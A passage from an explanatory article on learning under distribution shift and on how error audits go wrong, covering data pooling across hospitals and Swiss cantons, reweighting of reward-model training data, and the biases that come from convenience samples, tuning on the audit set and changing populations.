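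Under this assumption, using only the more informative sample is nearly as good as using both, but the analyst does not know in advance which sample is more informative. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore keep only the models that do nearly as well as possible on the training sample, then choose the one with the lowest error on the target sample. If the two distributions have different best models, the guarantee gets an extra term for the excess target error of the training distribution's best model, which is 48 points in world B.

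Even unrelated data can help. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, trace this to Stein's paradox, in which pulling simultaneous estimates of several quantities slightly towards an arbitrary point can reduce their total error. The benefit depends on how much weight the unrelated data is given, and they find that a simple formula fitted to measured errors can predict the best weight. But in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025), which studies an estimator that relies on nearby examples, the training sample gave no benefit for a target input outside the range of the training data.

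Organisations face this choice when they combine data from several sites. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) examines it with intensive-care records from several hospitals, where adding another hospital's patients can make a model worse. One alternative to weighting is to train one model on all the data and a second on the target site's data alone to predict the first model's errors. Jain, Bansak and colleagues tested this in *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) on employment among asylum seekers in 26 Swiss cantons. With random forests, the mean squared error was 0.096 for one pooled model, 0.097 for separate cantonal models and 0.092 for the two-stage method. Separate models did worst in the smallest cantons, so the full version of the method lets similar cantons share a correction.

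Another option is to learn a weight for every training example. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* does this for reward models by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the trained model's loss on a target set. The training data were about 155,000 comparisons by ordinary users, and the target was science, mathematics and coding questions with more reliable labels. Unweighted training gave a loss of 0.663 on new target examples, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, and learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. For every number of available target examples the researchers tried, the best result came from using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

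### How an audit goes wrong

An audit can fail for the same reasons as a training sample. The table gives examples for "always 1", except in the second row:

| Fault in the audit | Measured error | True target error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the faulty recording system, world B | 37.2% | 66% |
| The same fault, split rule | 46.8% | 18% |
| Convenience sample with 95% common inputs, world A | 11.7% | 37.2% |
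| Best of 20 equally good models on the same 100 labels, world A | about 28% | 37.2% |
| Rare share was 50% at the audit and is now 80%, world A | 27% | 37.2% |

*Labels from the same faulty source* make the measured error too low for a model that has learned the fault and too high for one that has not. Label errors unrelated to the model's mistakes normally make the measured error too high, as the formula for symmetric noise shows. Audit labels should therefore come from a more reliable process than the training labels, such as a biopsy instead of a second look at the scan. Meng attaches the same condition to the formula for biased samples, which accounts for who is in the sample but not for whether their recorded answers are true.

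A convenience sample can bias the measured error in either direction, depending on the sign of ρ. The measured error is too low if easy cases are more likely to get a label, and too high if the labels come mainly from complaints. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures. Of the 29 that differed significantly, 24 were too high and 5 too low, so a correction taken from one survey could easily have made another less accurate.

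A random sample becomes a convenience sample if some of its labels are never obtained. Suppose a hospital selects 100 scans, confirms 80 diagnoses and finds 10 mistakes among them. The error rate on the confirmed cases is 12.5%, but the error rate on all 100 scans could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Following up the 20 unconfirmed scans would probably be more useful than labelling another 100 easy cases.

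*Reusing the audit for tuning* makes the chosen model's measured error too low on average, because the choice favours models whose measured errors were low by chance. The figure of 28% in the table assumes that the 20 models' measured errors vary independently, and similar models would show a smaller effect. The finite-class bound from the start allows for the choice by widening the margin from 13.6 points for one model to 18.3 for 20. Keeping some labels back until the end is cleaner. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, one set of target examples determines the weights, another 100 examples determine when to stop training, and a third set provides the final score.

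When the target population changes, an old audit's estimate of the error will be too low if hard cases have become more common and too high if they have become rarer. Among the vaccination surveys, Delphi-Facebook's error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May. Bradley and colleagues note that this could have happened without any change in people's willingness to respond, because the correlation between willingness and vaccination could have grown as more people had the chance to get a vaccine.

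Repeating the audit helps, but it leaves fewer labels for each round. An analyst who can obtain 100 labels a year might collect 25 each quarter. In world A, each quarter's estimate would have a margin of about 19 points. Combining the four would reduce the margin to 9.5 points, but the result would be the average error over the year, which may differ from the current error.
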